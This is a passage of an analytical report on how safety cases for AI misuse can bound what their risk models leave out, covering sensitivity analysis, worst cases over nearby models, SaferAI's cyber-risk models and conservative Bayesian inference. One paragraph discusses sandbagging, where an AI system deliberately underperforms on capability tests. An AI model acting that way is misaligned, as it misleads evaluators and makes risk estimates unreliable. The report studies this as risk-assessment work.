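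Cinelli and Hazlett apply their method to whether being injured in an attack changed people's attitudes towards peace in Darfur, a region of Sudan. Attackers knew little about individuals, so who was injured within a village was arguably close to random, except that militias targeted women for sexual violence. A sceptic could object that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. The researcher can answer that no hidden factor is likely to predict injury as strongly as gender did. They show how to turn such a comparison into a formal limit on the bias. Informal comparisons with observed variables can mislead, they warn, because the hidden factor distorts the figures used for the comparison.

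Comparison with a known factor turns a tipping point into an error bound, but it is also the weakest step. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) relays a warning from the literature that there is no inherent reason for the bias from observed variables to reveal the bias from unobserved ones. The invented company would face this problem if it argued that no undiscovered weakness is worse than those it has found, because the weaknesses its tests cannot detect might be worse.

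Another objection is that the importance of an omitted variable relative to observed ones can be defined in many ways, and each definition leads to a different robustness check (*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, 2025). The differences can be large. In *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), the tipping point for a result about support for cutting spending on the poor was about 3% under one set of assumptions, but 54% when the analysis also limited the effect of omitted variables on the outcome. Whether a result counts as robust then depends partly on a subjective cut-off.

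An analyst can also calculate the wrong tipping point. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) examines a popular measure of how strong omitted variables must be to make an effect exactly zero. Whenever that measure is large, much weaker omitted variables can reverse the effect's direction, because the adjusted estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. This problem doesn't apply to Cinelli and Hazlett's measure, but it gives analysts preparing a safety case a reason to look for the weakest omission that would reverse the decision, instead of assuming that the risk rises smoothly towards the threshold.

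A more basic limitation of the E-value is that it depends only on R. Two studies with the same ratio have the same E-value, even if one adjusted for every likely confounder and the other for none. The E-value measures how strong a confounder must be to explain away the result, but not whether such a confounder exists. Cinelli and Hazlett accept more generally that a sensitivity analysis is useful only to the extent that researchers know enough about the subject to rule out confounders that would change the conclusion.

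### Worst cases over nearby models

Tipping-point analysis usually deals with one named omission at a time. Another approach considers every model close to the original and takes the highest risk among them. Glasserman and Xu (2014) developed a version of this for financial risk. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. If P is the original model and Q is an alternative, the divergence is the sum over all possible outcomes x:

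D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x))

The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is zero if the models give every outcome the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) usually differ, so relative entropy isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

The analyst sets a maximum divergence from the simplified model and finds the highest risk that any model within that limit allows. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) explains that the limit defines which models count, so nobody has to list them. This partly answers the objection by Frigg and colleagues that no one can write down all possible models, although the true model may still lie outside the limit.

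For the invented company, only the probability that an attempt succeeds matters. If it is p in the original model and q in the alternative, the smallest possible divergence between them is:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The company's estimate for p is 10⁻⁶. If it allows a divergence of 0.01 nats, q can be as high as about 1.6 × 10⁻³, which is 160 times the threshold of 10⁻⁵ and means about 16 successes a year. To keep q below the threshold, the company can allow a divergence of at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats.

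A divergence of 0.01 nats seems small for common events, since it would let the probability of heads in a coin toss rise from 50% to only about 57%. But the formula multiplies the logarithm of q/p by q, so a huge relative increase in the probability of a rare event adds little to the divergence. A model can therefore be almost exactly right about ordinary attempts and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the probability of a successful attack.

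The company might hope to narrow the range by using what it knows about each safeguard. *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation* does something similar for banks, whose trading partners may be most likely to default when they owe the most. It keeps the separate models of default and debt fixed and varies only the dependence between them. Because the worst case can be too pessimistic, the method can also limit how far the joint model departs from a reference model, as measured by relative entropy.

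Knowing each safeguard's failure rate exactly would hardly lower the worst case. If the company fixes each rate at 1 in 100 and again allows 0.01 nats, the worst case falls from about 1.57 to 1.52 successes per 1,000 attempts.

The maximum divergence is itself a guess, because measuring the divergence between the model and the truth would require knowing the truth. A company that wanted a favourable result could choose 10⁻⁵ nats, while a critic could choose 0.01 nats. The result also depends on how divergence is measured. Under total variation distance, a limit of 0.01 would allow a success probability of about 1 in 100, six times the worst case for 0.01 nats.

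The best reply is to run the calculation in reverse, as in a tipping-point analysis. Instead of picking a divergence, the company can calculate the largest one at which its safety claim still holds, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and ask what evidence would show that the model is that accurate.

If Q is true, the divergence D(Q‖P) is the average amount that each independent observation adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio favouring Q over P. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to about 3 nats. At 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats per attempt, it would take about 214,000 attempts on average to get that much evidence that the success rate was at the threshold instead of at the company's estimate, or more than 21 years at 10,000 attempts a year. A statement that the model is "approximately right" is therefore far too weak to support the safety claim.

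Test data can replace the guess, but then the method adds little. After N trials without a success, the observed success rate is zero, and its divergence from a candidate rate q is −ln(1 − q), or about q when q is small. If the company keeps every candidate within 3/N nats of the observed rate, the highest rate it keeps is about 3/N, which the rule of three gives directly.

The method also can't account for events to which the original model gives zero probability. If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit includes Q. The worst case covers any cause of success within the 10,000 attempts, even one that nobody has named, because the model gives success some probability. It doesn't cover a thief who runs a stolen copy of the AI elsewhere, because the model doesn't describe those uses. The company would have to add theft to the model and give it a probability,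 and the new worst case would depend on that probability.

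## How do published AI risk models treat what they leave out?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate the harm from AI misuse numerically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both teams come largely from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The papers give intervals for the numbers inside their models and measure which of those numbers matter most, but they mostly offer caveats about what the models leave out.

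The calculation has four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts first estimate the risk in a baseline world where attackers get no real help from AI, and then the risk when attackers have full access to an AI system of a given ability. The uplift is the second estimate divided by the first.

### Choosing the scenarios

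A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study models nine. The study favoured attacks common in the past, dropped unrealistic or near-identical ones, and kept only those where AI was expected to make a noticeable difference.

This selection lowers the sum, because the harm from a scenario can't be negative. If the nine estimates are right, their sum is at most the total risk, so it could refute a safety claim but not support one.

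Leaving out scenarios could make the estimated uplift too high or too low. Suppose the nine scenarios account for half of all losses, and AI doubles those losses but leaves the rest unchanged. The models would give an uplift of 2, although the overall uplift is 1.5. Leaving out an attack that only AI makes possible lowers the estimate instead. Such an attack has no uplift ratio of its own, because its baseline is zero.

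Murray and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards familiar attacks, which could lead them to miss scenarios such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. They reply that novel scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. To turn this caveat into a bound, they would need to put a figure on "fairly small" and justify it.

They also suggest comparing a single scenario with a threshold by working out how the scenario relates to the wider category it represents and scaling the threshold to match. For the invented company, the estimate of 0.01 successes a year would be low enough if the modelled route made up at least a tenth of the total risk. But the company would have to know the size of the omitted terms to know that share.

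### A ransomware model

In one of the nine scenarios, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues use these baseline figures for the number of attacks:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
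|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The group gets in 60% of the time. It then has a 50% chance of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of encrypting the systems. These probabilities multiply to about 11%, and the analysts put the attack's overall chance of technical success at about 10%. Roughly 30% of victims then pay, and the group hopes for about $100,000 on average.

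The most likely values give 200 successful attacks and 60 ransoms a year, or $6 million before the victims' recovery costs. These figures only indicate the scale. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values this way is statistically unsound, and they use simulation instead.

Even the number of attempts is very uncertain. If the two inputs in the table are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, the 90% interval runs from about 150 to 9,700 a year.

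The interval still leaves out most ransomware attackers. The analysts start with an estimated 700 affiliates, which are groups that rent ransomware from an operator. They narrow these to the 200 of the right size, then to the 80 that attack companies like this one, then to the 32 that both steal and encrypt data, and finally to the 10 or so that get in through a software flaw. The other eight scenarios may cover some of the remaining 690, but no value in this interval includes them.

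The figure of 700 includes the affiliates of only eight ransomware operators, although the analysts estimate that there are about 80. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the total would roughly double. Both ends of the interval for criminal groups would also roughly double, because both are calculated from 700 and differ only in the shares applied to it.

The published results for this scenario give uplift as a ratio, with bars that cover the middle half of the simulated values. When human experts supply the estimates, a few very high values pull the average above the top of the bar, so a reader who took the bar for the plausible range would rule out the model's average.

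### Splitting an attack into stages

The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The ransomware model uses 11 of them, and the attack must succeed at every one.

An attacker may also succeed by a route the model omits. Analysts normally allow for this with a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens through a cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term is important, but set it to zero for simplicity. If the modelled route works 10% of the time and an independent leak has a probability of 5%, the attacker's probability of success is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

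A leak term represents the omission with an input that a sensitivity analysis can vary, but it is not a bound, because somebody has to guess its size.

Splitting an attack into more parts can add omissions to a model. An expert who estimates whether a government hacking team will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such teams, but if the question lists particular techniques, the answer covers only those. Murray and colleagues accept that explicit pathways inevitably miss some possibilities, and they stop splitting when they think further splitting would add more error than it removes. Analysts could test whether splitting adds omissions by asking the same experts both kinds of question and comparing the totals.

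The models handle dependence between stages better than the invented company because experts estimate each stage's chance of success given success at the stage before. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each succeeds 90% of the time against weak targets and 10% against strong ones. If half the targets are weak, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time. Multiplying the average success rates of the five stages gives 3%, while conditioning each stage only on the one before it gives 23%. The models' method is exact if experts take success at one stage to mean success at all the earlier ones.

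The models leave out the dependence between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more people will probably attack when attacks work. For example, if 5 groups with a 5% success rate and 15 groups with a 15% success rate are equally likely scenarios, multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives an estimate that is 20% too low. Murray and colleagues mention this dependence and leave it for future research.

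### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The analysts connect these stages to AI using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws. Experts assume that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can do, then estimate, for example, how likely attackers with that system are to get into a network.

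Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and assume the scores are still somewhat informative.

Real systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result the analysts knew of in late 2025, a system solved five of 47 tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their difficulty ranking. These positions add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the analysts treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved two of those 14 and three harder ones. This approximation could understate the risk if an attack depends on one difficult skill.

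Tests might also miss some of a system's abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately did badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect this to be a common cause of underestimation in all their models, and to outweigh any other parameter once it is added. For example, a 10% chance that the tests missed an ability that multiplies every risk by ten would nearly double the expected total.

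### Disagreement and calibration

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each answered 50 questions about the ransomware scenario, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value was between those two. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

Nobody knows the true values, so the analysts could not check the experts' accuracy. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with their colleagues. Even a perfect correlation would not rule out an error that the whole group shared. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it.

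The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the analysts had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one eleventh as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

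This comparison tests how sensitive the results are to the choice of estimator, and the effect is very large. The error bars for the other eight scenarios do not include this effect. They may also be too narrow because the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones, and five answers from one language model can share the same mistake.

Experts also reviewed the baseline figures. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who misses 60% of false figures would still catch all three about 6% of the time. The experiment also didn't test whether reviewers notice omissions, which could be done by removing a stage or a route from the model.

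### What the simulated interval covers

The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected harm. It repeats this many times. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, the results reflect that some experts are pessimistic about everything.

Every draw contains the same scenarios and stages. A missing scenario adds zero harm to every draw, so running more draws will not widen the interval to account for it. The distributions for quantities also have fixed minimums and maximums, so the simulation cannot produce a loss per attack above the fitted maximum.

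The interval also describes uncertainty about average yearly harm, not the harm in a particular year. Suppose experts know that an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year and the interval has no width, yet on average one year in 100 has $10 billion of damage. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims about the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount, but their simulation gives the probability that expected annual damage exceeds it. To support claims about actual annual damage, they would also have to simulate chance events, which they list as a possible extension. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

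A change in the width of a range can also move the estimate. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI systems of late 2025. One reason was that the language model expected AI tools to get in the attackers' way. Another was that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The average of the distribution for quantities is:

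average = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

With a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator raises the most likely value to 11 but narrows the range to 5–17, the average falls to 11. Part of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore come from the way the language model states its uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues also found that the four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty in the total.

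### Errors in both directions

Some omissions make the estimates too high:

| What the models leave out | Likely effect on the estimate | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the AI system | Too high | Worst-case assumption |
| New defences against AI-assisted attacks | Too high | Caveat |
| Attacks unlike past ones | Too low | Caveat |
| Other routes to success | Too low | Caveat, with the leak set to zero |
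| Rare, extreme losses | Too low | Caveat |
| Abilities that tests miss | Too low | Caveat |

The risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Of the models' assumptions, this one comes closest to giving an upper bound, because ignoring safeguards can only overstate this part of the risk. The analysts justify it by pointing out that people can still get around the safeguards of leading AI systems.

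Murray and colleagues mention one bound from historical data in a different field, where the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline risk can be. For example, if there had been no attacks for 20 years, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.15 a year with 95% confidence. That limit applies to the conditions of those 20 years, so it does not bound the risk from attackers with much better AI.

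The errors in the two directions may partly cancel, but without knowing their sizes, nobody can say whether a total is too high or too low.

### The dispute over false precision

Touzet and colleagues argue that decision-makers need scenarios to get a comprehensive picture of the risk and estimates to make decisions about trade-offs.

Numbers also make disagreement easier to examine. Two experts who both expect AI to increase attacks "significantly" may have very different increases in mind. If one estimates a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 10, they can look for the assumption behind the difference, and later evidence can count against one of the estimates.

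The main objection is that a number can look more certain than the evidence justifies. A total in dollars is easy to compare with a threshold, and the safety case may cite it without its caveats.

The two SaferAI papers differ on how far to trust the numbers. The methodology paper takes the view that intervals and simulation make it possible to reach overall conclusions with high confidence. The cyber study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This advice fits the evidence better, since changing the estimator could alter the estimated increase in risk more than tenfold.

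Coarser estimates are one possible compromise. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but a missing scenario can still put the estimate in the wrong band.

Another approach is to use the models only for comparisons, such as which defence to pay for first. Suppose a defence halves the success rate of the modelled route from 10% to 5%. If attackers also have a 5% chance of succeeding by routes outside the model (the leak), the overall rate falls from 14.5% to 9.75%, or by about a third. Two defences against the same route would still rank in the right order. But a company might wrongly prefer fixing one kind of software flaw to keeping offline backups, because the model omits the other attacks that backups also help with. Comparisons between scenarios are even less reliable,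 since one scenario's estimate can be lower simply because its model covers less.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. A decision therefore doesn't have to be based on a risk estimate alone. But they point out that AI developers don't understand their systems well enough yet to give the strong guarantees needed to meet such requirements.

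The argument that numbers allow learning holds only if someone compares the numbers with what happens. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Their ransomware model also predicts that once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They warn that such a rise will be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because AI systems and attacks are changing at the same time. Still, a count of real attacks can include attackers and routes that the model omits, so if the count differs greatly from the prediction, it could reveal an omission that no simulation would.

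## How should the chance that the argument is wrong change the estimate?

A very low risk estimate can be much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. The real risk then depends mostly on how likely the argument is to fail and how high the risk is if it does.

Ord and colleagues start from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, since no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, with ¬A meaning that the argument is unsound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but the decision needs P(X):

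P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that even if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The flawed case then adds one in a million to the total risk and the sound case adds just under one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total, which would still be one in a million even if the report called the catastrophe impossible.

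For most everyday risks, this correction is too small to matter. An extra one in a million makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%. Ord and colleagues add that the same increase matters little for a house fire, but a lot if a billion people could die.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an analyst could take Newton's law of gravity as the theory. The model would specify which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation would work out their paths. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then:

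P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

They count Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory and the Castle Bravo prediction as a failure of the model. They use this division instead of the usual division into parameter and model uncertainty, which leaves out calculation errors and failures of the background theory. The formula assumes that calculation errors are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate, which is convenient but doubtful. A more detailed model may be more adequate but also give its programmers more chances to make mistakes.

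Their evidence on error rates dates from 2008 or earlier, and none of it measures risk estimates directly:

- About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations.
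- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.
- Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%.

From the dosing errors, they suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

These rates count different things. Most spreadsheet errors probably don't change the conclusion, while a retraction usually means that a paper's main result has failed. An analyst therefore has to define a flaw the same way when estimating P(¬A) and P(X|¬A). If every error counts as a flaw, P(¬A) is high but P(X|¬A) is low, because most errors barely affect the risk. Combining the spreadsheet error rate with the danger from a fundamental mistake would greatly overstate the total risk.

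### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. For an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, physicists had put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

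The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case therefore shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but not that the collider was more dangerous than they thought.

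For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable loss. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the acceptable limit is 1,000 expected deaths, then:

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

They generously assume that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below about 0.15%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the limit would be 0.015%. They conclude that the safety report alone was not enough to go ahead, because nobody had justified a probability below the limit, though they do not claim that the true probability is above it.

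The weak point is P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. A flaw in a safety report leaves the reader with whatever she would have believed without the report, since the flaw isn't itself evidence of danger. A physicist might say that, even without a report, the chance of an experiment destroying the planet was far below 0.15%. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a Reflective Altruism blog post, similarly criticizes other high-stakes arguments for assigning non-negligible probabilities to implausible claims without substantial new evidence. Ord and colleagues would answer that a very low probability needs evidence too. Their answer is the better one in a safety case, because the developer has the burden of proof. But it justifies asking for more evidence, and doesn't make 0.15% a reasonable estimate.

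The formula is more convincing as an objection to extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Even if the chance of disaster were only 1 in 10 billion if the argument were flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁰ for the overall probability to be that low, and no human argument is that reliable.

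### Objections to the argument

Doubt about an argument could also lower the estimate, because a flaw might have made the risk look too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning applies to many less extreme estimates. Correcting a mistake could lower the invented company's estimate of 0.01 successes a year by at most 0.01, but could raise it by 10 or more. The reasoning fails when the estimate is already very pessimistic, since correcting a mistake could then easily lower it.

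A second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that no new argument can help because some chance of a flaw always remains. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments for its safety: any black holes would decay; any that didn't decay would be unable to lose their electric charge; and if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But one mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them, so multiplying these chances has the same weakness as multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards.

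Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so the argument might also seem to imply that no action is acceptable. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works when someone compares two actions, but not when a safety case compares one action with a fixed threshold, because an equally risky alternative does not bring the action below the threshold. A very low threshold could rule out dropping the pencil, and the sensible response would then be to change the threshold or compare the alternatives.

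*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability, and it considers the same objection to this principle. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This may make the objection irrelevant to AI, but it doesn't answer the objection for risks that really are tiny.

Ord and colleagues could also be wrong, so their argument applies to itself. To account for this, they suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure. This reply is a convincing defense of the method, but it doesn't support the two illustrative 1 in 1,000 figures that produced the one in a million.

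### A bound that includes doubt

Engineers can turn the formula into an upper bound by using a worst case for the term that nobody can estimate. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a claim that a system fails on at most a fraction qL of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. An assessor has confidence of at least pL in this claim. If the claim is false, she is sure that the failure rate is no higher than qH. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most:

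pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

With a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹, 99% confidence in the argument, and a worst-case rate of 10⁻³ if the argument is wrong, the bound is about 10⁻⁵. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻¹² would barely change the bound, so it is more useful to reduce the doubt or the worst-case rate.

Suppose the invented company is 95% confident that its service has at most 0.01 successes a year, and sure that it has at most 10. The same formula works for yearly rates:

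0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.51 successes a year

This is five times the threshold of 0.1. A shared weakness affecting 1 in 1,000 attempts would cause the worst case of 10.

With this worst case, the company needs about 99.1% confidence in its claim to get below the threshold. If it is sure only that each safeguard lets through 1 attempt in 100, the worst case is 100 successes a year and it needs 99.91%. If every attempt might succeed, it needs 99.9991%.

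A fallback claim could help more. Suppose the company has separate evidence that, even if its main argument fails, there is a 90% chance that the service has at most 0.5 successes a year. The bound becomes:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10) ≈ 0.08

This is below the threshold, even though the company is no more confident in its main claim. The fallback evidence must still hold when the main argument is wrong. A test of all three safeguards together might meet this condition, but another calculation that assumes independence would not. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend such chains of claims, and want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Without those records, pL and qH are largely matters of judgement.

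Engineers have sometimes handled doubt less formally. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software protecting Britain's Sizewell B reactor failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that people at one stage seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Regulators accepted the weaker figure after a review of the whole plant, and later testing supported it.

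If nothing rules out a system that always fails, qH is 1. The bound then requires the assessor to be 99.91% confident that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 before she can use an estimate of 1 in 1,000. With 99% confidence, she can use only about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues call this too conservative to be practical until the assessor also has a record of successful operation.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

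In Bayesian inference, the prior for a failure rate is a probability distribution over all its possible values, and an assessor can rarely justify a complete one. She may be able to say that she is 80% confident in a rate below 1 in 100,000, but not how the remaining 20% is spread over higher rates. If she picks a convenient curve, the result may depend on beliefs she doesn't hold. If few or no failures have been observed, the data may be too weak to correct those beliefs.

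Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with what the assessor did say, and reports the worst result. For the probability of failure on the next demand, Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two possible rates. One is the claimed limit qL, with probability pL. The other is a higher rate z, with the remaining probability. After n demands without a failure, the bound is the highest value, over all z, of:

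[pL × qL × (1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL) × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [pL × (1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL) × (1 − z)ⁿ]

Before the system has faced any demands, the worst value of z is 1, which means the system always fails. A single success rules that out. As the failure-free record grows, high values of z become hard to believe and low values add little to the risk, so the worst value lies in between and gradually falls.

Suppose we are 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound then starts at about 0.2. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case value of z is about 1 in 900 and the bound falls to just under 1 in 10,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use this example to show that progress can feel slow, since the bound is still almost ten times the rate originally claimed.

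The 2011 paper gives results for a claimed rate of at most 0.0005:

| Clean demands | 90% confidence | 99% confidence | 99% confidence, including a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the middle two columns, the bound can never fall below 0.0005, however long the clean record. The assessor has not said how far below 0.0005 the rate might be, so the worst prior puts all her confidence at that value. In the last column, she also gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults at all, which lets the bound keep falling towards zero. That belief may be reasonable for a simple program that engineers have formally verified, but it is much harder to defend for a language model that learned to refuse harmful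 requests from examples.

If the invented company had 95% prior confidence that the success rate is at most 1 in a million, a little over 2,100 clean attempts would bring the bound down to the threshold of 1 in 100,000, without assuming that the worst case is 10 successes a year. The rule of three required 300,000 trials, but that calculation didn't use prior confidence and addressed a different question. With 50% prior confidence, the company would need about 31,000 clean attempts. The reduction therefore depends heavily on the 95% figure, and the company would need good evidence for it.

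*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests deriving prior confidence in a neural network from theoretical bounds on how well it handles new inputs, then updating that confidence with operational data. These bounds hold only under certain conditions, so any doubt about those conditions has to lower the prior confidence.

### The worst case depends on the question

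A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. Suppose the company asks, after the 2,100 clean attempts, how confident it can be that the success rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior for its earlier question puts the doubt at a success rate of about 1 in 2,100. The clean attempts count strongly against that rate, so the company would calculate a confidence of about 98.1% using this prior.

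But the worst prior for the new question puts the doubt at a rate just above 1 in 100,000, and at that rate 2,100 clean attempts are almost no evidence. Confidence is only about 95.1%, hardly more than before the tests. To reach 99%, the company would need about 183,000 clean attempts. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that assessors of self-driving cars can become overoptimistic by confusing such questions.

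The decision can also change depending on whether the threshold applies to the average number of successes in a year or to the probability of at least one. The bound on the average is 0.51. Under the same beliefs, the probability of at least one success is at most about 6%, because the bad case, with its ten or so successes in a year, has only a 5% chance. A rate of 0.1 a year corresponds to a probability of about 9.5%, so the service would fail a threshold on the average but pass the corresponding threshold on the probability. The average is the better measure if every success does harm. The probability might be suitable if the company could detect the first success and close the service before the next.

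### Correlated demands and changed systems

The calculations so far assume that demands are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about this assumption by using a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. They find that a long record without failures can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is low.

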